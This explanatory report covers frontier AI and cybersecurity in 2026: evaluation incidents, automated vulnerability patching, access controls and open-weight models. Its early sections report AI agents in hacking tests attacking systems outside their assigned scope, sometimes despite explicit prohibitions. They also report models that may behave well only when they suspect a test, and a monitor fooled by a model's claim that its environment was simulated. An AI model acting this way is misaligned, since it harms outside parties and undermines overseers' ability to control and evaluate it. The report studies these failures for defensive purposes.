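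Anthropic's newer models did better than its older ones, but OpenAI's did worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in pre-release tests. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside its assigned task.

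Anthropic's improvement is uncertain for a different reason. Its newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour. The experiments so far can't separate the two, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could look identical to one that would behave well anyway.

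The measured rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic ran its own replication of a different incident and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, but had rates of 1 percent or less in AISI's scenarios. Much of the difference may be because the only solution to Anthropic's task lay outside the stated scope. The ranking is more reliable than any single percentage, since Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models in both sets of tests.

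### Training, test design or security

Observers have blamed the models' training, the design of the tests and ordinary security failings. All three contributed to the incidents, but each needs a different remedy.

The test-design explanation is well supported. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safeguards, and was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. AISI has since accepted that it did not revisit the risk quickly enough as models improved. Two other findings also support this explanation. OpenAI's problems were concentrated in unsolved tasks, and an explicit prohibition had a large effect in the replays. Stating the scope, checking that a task has a solution and closing unnecessary connections all take much less work than retraining a model.

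But test design can't explain why models behave so differently in the same scenarios, or why some attacked outsiders even when their instructions named a specific target. A person given the same incomplete instructions would not normally conclude that attacking outsiders was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They had no access to the training data, so this is a hypothesis.

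Anthropic, which does have access, found only partial support for the training explanation. In September it published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. In July it had called three of these closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and that their behaviour showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which counts against the simplest version of the training explanation. Adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning.

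One of those incidents shows that an agent can know a target is real and still misjudge whether it is in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

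Security failings determined how much damage the agents could do. OpenAI missed early warnings, and Hugging Face had weaknesses that a human intruder might also have found. The agents' persistence made these weaknesses more harmful. Forlini reports that they took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed. That is two or three a minute over the four or five days of the attack. An employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated destructive commands in the company's cloud systems. Such caution limits damage, but the company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

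The ordinary security explanation therefore accounts for why the attacks succeeded or failed, while training and test design explain why they happened. Better containment is the most urgent remedy because it works even when nobody knows why a model misbehaves. But it would not remove the model's tendency to misbehave, and many useful agents need access to the internet and other people's systems, which limits how tightly they can be contained.

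### From tests to everyday use

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* points out that all these incidents involved tests of hacking ability with safeguards deliberately off. Such tests show what a model may attempt with few restrictions. A public version has different instructions, filters and permissions, so the tests don't measure how often it would do the same.

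The instructions, scaffold and filters used with a model can make a large difference. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffold that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both are the developers' own estimates, made afterward on cases they already knew about, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of incident.

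Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many attacks if agents do enough work. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of unprotected runs led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to one in a thousand, and a million similar runs would still produce a thousand attacks. The real rate should be far lower, because ordinary tasks are much less likely than exploit development to lead to an attack. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training, testing and internal research, and found no other incidents as serious as the four it had already identified. This suggests such incidents are rare, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

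Safeguards that rely on a model's written reasoning may be less dependable than those that examine its actions. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But when Anthropic ran a similar monitor on the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The same false belief can arise outside tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal working traffic. Most of those cases are probably harmless, but a model that wrongly thinks its actions have no real effects has less reason to be careful.

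## What the same skill does for defenders

A model that can find a way into a system can also show the system's owner what to repair. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three ways defenders can use models: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to them. Most of the public evidence is about hardening, especially finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

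### From a flaw to an installed patch

To fix a vulnerability, defenders have to find it, confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, write a patch, test the patch and install it on the machines that run the software. Only some of these steps can be checked quickly and reliably, whereas a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle has a single check that determines whether it has been solved.

| Stage | Quick check | What the check leaves open |
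|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | A crash or a broken rule signals a possible flaw | Code that never crashes in a test can still be unsafe |
| Confirm it | Reliable for memory errors, often missing for flaws that depend on what the owner intended | Whether an attacker could reach the flaw |
| Judge its severity | None | Who uses the software, and how |
| Write a patch | The program still builds | Whether the patch addresses the cause |
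| Test the patch | The known harmful input no longer works, and the project's existing tests pass | Every input that nobody tested |
| Install it | The machine reports the new version | Forgotten copies, and whether the new version breaks something |

Language models are strongest in the first two rows, where they can work by trial and error much as they do in a CTF.

### Why a patch is harder to check than an exploit

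To prove that a program has a flaw, one working example is enough. Write H(P, x) for the statement that input x makes program P break a security rule. An exploit shows that H(P, x) is true for some x. A good patch turns P into a new program, Q, that meets two conditions:

for every input x, H(Q, x) is false

for every legitimate input x, Q does what P was supposed to do

Even if the first condition covers only the flaw in question, there can be too many inputs to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but someone first has to state exactly what the program should do, and few projects have such a statement.

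Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name but doesn't check the length, and a 100-character name crashes it. A patch that rejects names of 100 characters or more stops that crash and passes a test that repeats it, but a 90-character name still overruns the space. A patch that rejects every name longer than 20 characters removes the flaw but also locks out people with long names. If the project's own tests use only short names, this patch passes too.

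Generating more candidate patches doesn't solve the problem, because the check can still accept wrong ones. The difference probably affects training too, since a developer can reward working exploits more reliably than good patches.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic patching was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run in August 2025 by DARPA, a US military research agency. Seven teams' systems searched real open-source software for flaws and tried to fix them without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a review of the contest, that the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers had planted most of the flaws so that models could not simply recall a published fix, though they usually based them on past flaws.

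The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63. It also describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws the systems found, but 43 is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those found.

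The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while the later review counts 25 and 12. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and none of the 6 real flaws in C programs was patched. After the contest, the finalists kept looking for flaws to earn extra prize money, and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

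DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per task, is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, which could be a patch, a crash-triggering input or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw found and $6,600 for each one patched, by DARPA's counts. Those figures are too high for a single system, because seven teams were doing the same work in parallel. They also leave out the two years people spent building the systems.

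About half of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes, and it found 34 of the 63. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly because language models could infer what kind of input the code expected. But several systems crashed or stalled partway through the final. A system that used only basic techniques and kept running would have finished in the top three.

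The review's most useful result for defenders is that many patches passed automatic checks but were rejected by human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the flaws, but human reviewers accepted its patches for only 33. The other agent's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws and satisfied the reviewers for 31. Running the models cost about $340 for the whole experiment, and the human review took two person-weeks.

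The rejected patches failed in several ways. Some agents stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without finding out why the loop never ended. Others fixed the route that led to the crash but left a second route open. A patch to an image library prevented the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. Another patch removed a line that freed memory, so the program slowly used more and more of it.

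The contest systems were usually more careful than these two agents, but not always. Their patch accuracy ranged from 23 to 100 percent. The team with perfect accuracy ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, although it may also have worked on easier flaws. Contest rules did little to discourage guessing, because a team that was right only half the time on a challenge lost just 6 percent of its score for it. A volunteer who receives a doubtful patch has to spend time checking it whether or not it is good.

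### Project Glasswing

Newer models find vulnerabilities much faster, but the later stages have not kept up. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software before such models became widely available. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. When Carlini and colleagues published the first results on April 7, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched.

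Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

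Organizations like Mozilla can patch their own code as soon as they understand a flaw. In open-source projects, Anthropic had to report each flaw to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and wait for them to patch it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that as of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6 percent. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and 629, or 12 percent, had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day, and about 3 a day were patched.

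Many of the unpatched flaws were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a finder publishes the details. But even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, only 39 percent of those flaws would have had a patch more than five months later. This estimate is rough because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches, and because the November figures leave out duplicates that earlier totals had included (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

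The 629 patched flaws are an even smaller share, less than 2 percent, of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found by November. No person had yet reviewed most of the 37,966, so an unknown number are not real. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and judged 94 percent of them valid.

Companies that patch their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they could change the code directly. Some of these flaws may also have been easier to fix. Anthropic found that several open-source maintainers were so short of time that they asked it to slow down. In August it put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, TNW (2026) reports. The credits pay for model use, which helps with writing patches but doesn't give maintainers more time.

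Judging severity proved harder than the 89 percent agreement in Anthropic's April sample suggested. In May, reviewers checked a larger sample of flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved such a high rating.

Maintainers have been even more sceptical. Among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they also have a reason to prefer low ratings, because a serious flaw means urgent work.

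Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the share of findings that Anthropic counts as real, because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited one. A better objection is that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202.

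### curl's year of reports

The curl project shows what this flow of reports is like for the maintainers who receive it. A handful of people maintain the program and its library, which run in an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years.

Until early 2026, the problem was false reports. People asked a chatbot to find a flaw, sent in whatever it produced, and hoped for a reward. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some, but they could open new accounts, and publicly shaming them only partly worked. In January, curl stopped paying rewards.

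Then the reports improved. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), about 15 or 16 percent of them described a confirmed vulnerability by April, and the volume had doubled again. At the end of May, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

Better reports gave the maintainers more work. They are done with a false report once they reject it, but after confirming a real one they have to judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, prepare a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. If a false report takes one hour and a real one takes ten, a team that gets 30 reports a month, 5 percent of them real, needs about 44 hours. If it gets 60 reports and 16 percent are real, it needs about 146 hours, more than three times as many for twice the reports.

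A project can ignore reports that are nearly always wrong, but ignoring reports of real flaws leaves its users exposed. Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on the list, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview at first found only one minor vulnerability in curl, in May. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that three of its four false alarms described behaviour already mentioned in the documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone.

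The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports in July. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) calls this possibly their best decision in a long while. No emergency interrupted the pause, though Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. In October the team brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. The same release fixed 21 less severe flaws.

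On October 26, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Anyone can now help assess them or check a proposed fix, but attackers can read about them before a corrected release is out. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg accepts that risk because, he says, the maintainers are exhausted. He also hopes more people will notice incomplete fixes. Whenever curl announces patches, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for anything the patches missed.

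In November, a scanning service from Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message. The team confirmed 5, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 came with a suggested patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the confirmed share. Stenberg considered the reports good but thought far too many of them classified bugs as security flaws.

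Only some of the suggested patches were nearly right, and most fixes still took human effort. This is one project's experience, but it suggests that the patching problem from the AI Cyber Challenge remained fifteen months later, even with much better models.

By then, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 in its whole history as of May. Most of these flaws would otherwise have stayed in the code for somebody else to find, so the rise doesn't mean that curl had become less safe. Stenberg says that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that handling a high volume of high-quality reports is a much harder challenge.

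### Installing patches, and hurrying them

A patch protects a computer only after it is installed. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company that had found an old copy of curl's library, with several known vulnerabilities, on its Windows computers. The company wanted the curl project to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the library, and only that application's makers knew how they had built it.

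Once a patch is published, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, and a model can do much of that work. In the automated attack on French websites, the attackers' system built exploits for flaws that software makers had just patched.

Suppose an exploit appears four days after a patch is released. An organization that installs patches every 30 days, on a schedule unrelated to the release, has an 87 percent chance of still being exposed when the exploit arrives. The chance is 43 percent with weekly installation and zero with daily installation. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), official guidance published in June, warns that AI leaves organizations less time to patch. It advises them to install updates quickly, expose fewer systems to the internet, and assume that an attacker will get in anyway.

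Installing a patch quickly leaves less time to test it. Suppose a patch installed at once has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage, and a week of testing would cut this to 0.5 percent. If a break-in costs 20 times as much as an outage, the week of testing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.075 percentage points to the risk of a break-in. As attackers get faster, waiting a week adds more risk, so it can be right to install patches sooner and accept more outages.

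### Who gains during the transition

Defenders keep some advantages even as models improve. They can search their own code for vulnerabilities before they release it, with the full source, as many attempts as they can pay for, and no risk of setting off an alarm. They can also change the system, by removing a feature nobody needs or adding a second barrier in case the first fails.

The classic counterargument is that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Fixing 10 of the flaws lowers this only to 65 percent, while fixing 18 lowers it to 19 percent. A half-finished clean-up therefore adds little safety, and in the autumn of 2026 most of the clean-up that Project Glasswing had started in open-source software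 was much less than half finished.

This calculation assumes that the defender fixes flaws at random, which is probably too pessimistic. If both sides use similar models, the flaws a defender finds first will tend to be the ones an attacker would have found. Some evidence supports this overlap. Garrity counted 18 published Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Stenberg thinks other people would have found the November flaws if Anthropic had not. But curl kept receiving valid reports after several AI tools had searched its code, so the overlap is far from complete.

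When a defender has built several barriers, an attacker needs more than one flaw to get through. If the chance of getting past each of three independent barriers is 65 percent, the chance of getting past all three is 27 percent. The standard protections in ExploitGym worked this way and prevented most of the models' successes.

During the transition, much depends on who searches old code for flaws first and how quickly the fixes spread. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. The figures on patching support that concern. Models have reduced the work of finding and exploiting flaws, which is all attackers need to do, by more than they have reduced the work of reviewing and installing fixes.

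### The long run

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They point to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but are now routinely used to protect open-source software. The comparison is encouraging, but a fuzzer only finds crashes, while a model can also turn them into exploits. Anthropic also sells the models it recommends to defenders. The stronger argument is that defenders can fix new flaws before the software is released.

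A hypothetical example shows how checking new code differs from clearing old flaws. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws, and each month its developers add 2 and fix 5 percent of those that remain. The total falls towards 40, the level at which they fix as many as they add. About 126 are left after one year and 65 after three. If a model then reviews all new code and catches half of the new flaws before release, the total falls towards 20, but about 117 still remain after one year. Checking new code eventually halves the number of flaws, but it makes little difference at first, when nearly all the danger comes from code written years ago.

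Curl already works partly like this. AI tools comment on each proposed change alongside the human reviewers, and Stenberg says the code would be worse without the tools.

Developers can also remove whole classes of flaw by redesigning software, for example by rewriting it in a programming language that prevents most memory errors. The benefit varies by program. For curl, Stenberg estimates that such a language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17 percent. In November, somebody published an AI-written version of curl in one of these languages, at a claimed cost of $8,600. During the roughly three weeks that the AI agents worked on it, the original project fixed some 200 bugs, and the new version included none of those fixes. Rewriting a program has become much less expensive, but somebody still has to maintain the result.

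How soon defenders benefit will depend on the software. A large browser security team can find a flaw, fix it and update most users within weeks. Volunteers maintaining a project may take months to do the same. Some industrial equipment runs old software for decades and may never receive a patch, so its owners have to rely on keeping it off the internet and detecting intruders early.

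## Limiting who can use the skill, and for what

Old flaws can stay unpatched for months or years, so it matters who gets the strongest models first. A company that sells access to a hosted model, one that runs on the company's own computers, can refuse some requests, check who its customers are, or admit only chosen partners. These controls are much harder to design because a request doesn't show what the sender plans to do with the answer.

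### The same request from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. The sender may want to patch the code or to attack someone who uses it. Requests for a working exploit are just as ambiguous, since penetration testers and criminals both need one. After installing a patch, an administrator may want an input that triggers the old flaw, to check that the update worked. The same input would work against companies that haven't updated.

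Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a request can reveal:

odds after the request = odds before × P(request | attacker) / P(request | defender)

Suppose 1 percent of the people using a model for security work are attackers and the rest are defenders. If attackers are 50 times as likely as defenders to ask for help stealing passwords, someone who asks has a 34 percent chance of being an attacker. Refusing everyone who asks would still turn away about two defenders for every attacker. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to ask for proof that a flaw is real, someone who asks still has a 1 percent chance of being an attacker. The wording of that request contains no information about its purpose, so no filter can improve on that estimate from the wording alone.

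A longer record of a user's activity separates defenders from attackers better than a single request does, because defenders usually go on to write and test a patch, while attackers try to break into someone else's server.

### Five kinds of control

Developers usually combine several controls, because each depends on different information.

| Control | What the decision depends on | Whom or what it stops | Cost to legitimate users |
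|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The request and the conversation so far | People who ask for something openly harmful | Lost help when honest work looks harmful |
| Automatic screening | Signs of an attack in the text and in the use of tools | People whose activity resembles an attack | Interruptions and false alarms |
| Verified access | Identity, employer and type of work | Anonymous users, and people with no defensive role | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of some who would qualify in fairness |
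| Restricted release | The developer's choice of partners | Almost everyone else | Most defenders have to wait |
| Approval of an agent's actions | Each proposed action and its target | Agents that go beyond their task | Time and attention |

Refusal works best on requests that few honest people would make. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Screening adds a separate program, called a classifier, that looks for suspicious activity whether or not the model has agreed to help. OpenAI warned that both measures might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. False alarms can also affect people who aren't doing security work, such as writers, because an article about an attack shares much of its vocabulary with the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is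 science fiction that happened*, complains that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread the article and passed the job to a less capable model.

Verified access lowers the odds that a user is an attacker before they make any request. In the example above, suppose an identity check turns away 90 percent of attackers and 20 percent of defenders. The odds then fall from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 790, but one defender in five is left with a more restricted model. Verification may also deter some people who would pass it, because the provider would know who they were.

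Approval rules address a different risk, that the agent itself oversteps. They offer little protection against a malicious customer who also gives the approvals. The time they take depends on how many actions need approval. If a security test takes 300 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take two and a half hours. If only 5 percent of the actions need approval, such as those that touch a system outside an agreed list, the approvals take less than eight minutes.

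Rules enforced by software are also more dependable than instructions. In the replays of its attack on a software project, Mythos 5 sometimes went ahead despite a written prohibition. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training should reduce overstepping, but a blocked network connection stops the model even when it misjudges its scope.

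### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's access tiers

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The company was worried because the model could write exploits for the flaws it found, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone, so the decision withheld less from the public than it seemed. The company planned to develop safeguards on its weaker Opus models first and eventually release Mythos-class models widely.

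The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. A short list of large organizations leaves out most hospitals, small companies and independent researchers. Those left out still benefit indirectly, because much of the software they run comes from the partners, but they can't use the model to search the software they wrote themselves for vulnerabilities.

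Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release similarly powerful models within 6 to 18 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month as Mythos Preview, already came close to it on some tests but was well behind at exploiting software with standard protections on. A restricted release by one company therefore gains an uncertain amount of time, even relative to its closest competitors.

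OpenAI relied more on checking users. It began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

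OpenAI argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that objective checks should decide instead. But it initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It also warned of limits where it can't see how customers use a model, such as when they have arranged for it to keep none of their data. A security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may therefore have to choose between that promise and the most permissive model.

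By August, OpenAI had split Daybreak, its wider security programme, into Blue and Red tiers and added GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, after reaching what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of security skill (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but reserve its full security abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026).

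GPT-6 Cyber, launched on November 5, has the tightest conditions of these models. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an organization must be a Daybreak Red member, get separate approval for this model, and enforce multi-factor login for its staff. A few approved customers got access first, and the other Red members were to follow. The model costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

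TrustList also repeats OpenAI's score for the model on ExploitGym, 48.5 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safeguards off, the general models of the same generations scored slightly lower, with GPT-6 Astra at 42.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3 percent. The test conditions may have differed, but the small gaps suggest that approved customers mostly gain permission to use skills the general model already has. If so, the safeguards on the public version of Astra matter a great deal, because they keep ordinary users from using almost the same ability.

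### When safeguards block an investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and had a very long log of their actions to analyse. It first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

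Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Its analysis agents then did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

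Willison thinks the restrictions may be making people less safe. Defenders who use the best hosted models face refusals, while attackers can use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which seem to have few comparable limits. He blames the restrictions partly on the US government's threat of export controls.

The incident supports only part of this argument. The attacking agents were OpenAI's own, running with reduced safeguards in a test, so no criminal had gained an advantage from an open-weight model. But safeguards did hinder the defender, and the harm could have been worse for a victim without the staff or hardware to run a large model. Verified access is the obvious remedy, provided that the organization arranges it before an attack and the approved model accepts raw attack logs. To judge whether safeguards do more harm than good, outsiders would need to know how many attackers they stop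 and how many defenders they delay.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what any of these controls can achieve. After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can remove the safeguards trained into the model. AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. It also recognizes the benefits Hugging Face relied on: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and count on nobody changing it.

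In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights are private. It tested two of the strongest open-weight models, looked for closed models with similar results, and measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
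| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of the gap is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated networks falls outside the newer range, so that range describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. The gap has probably narrowed, but these figures can't show precisely by how much, because the two ranges overlap slightly and the newer one comes from only two models.

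The evidence from the short exercises is stronger. AISI used 70 of them, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty. But only eight exercises were at expert level, the level most relevant to serious attacks. On the 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

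Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On exercises that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run on the simulated network, someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, but the extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past a difficult step.

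These costs are approximate because AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from those models, so it probably underestimated their skill slightly. The real lag might be shorter for a determined user.

### What a delay is worth

Access controls can't keep a skill from attackers permanently, but they can help because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a company gives a new model only to defenders, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. The defenders have those six months to find and patch flaws before attackers can use the same skill without a provider monitoring them. If the company also releases a public version with safeguards that work, most attackers still have to wait for the open-weight model. If the safeguards fail, or thieves copy the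 weights, the defenders have less time.

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar case in an August letter, writing that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell the products they want defenders to use, but AISI's estimate independently supports a window of months rather than years.

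A delay of a few months may not be enough, because open-source projects have been slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported. The delay helps most where somebody has time to write and install patches.

AISI warns against adding its lag of 4 to 7 months to April 2026 to predict that an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview between August and November. Its study compared open-weight models with closed models from February or earlier, before the jumps in skill by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag can also be measured only for a level of skill that open-weight models have already reached, so the data leave out any level that is taking them unusually long to reach.

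Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every five months, and open-weight models improve at the same pace but five months behind, so they are always one doubling short. If a new closed model then gains two extra doublings at once, open-weight models are three doublings short and would take 15 months to match it at their usual pace. But if their developers learn how to make the same jump, they could match it in five months or less. AISI's study can't show which of these would happen. Defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter delay, because preparing too late is likely to do more damage than preparing too early.

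### Limits on cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. The US government has asked companies to pause research in this field, which goes further than controlling access to models.

Anthropic published some of its early results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which described two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

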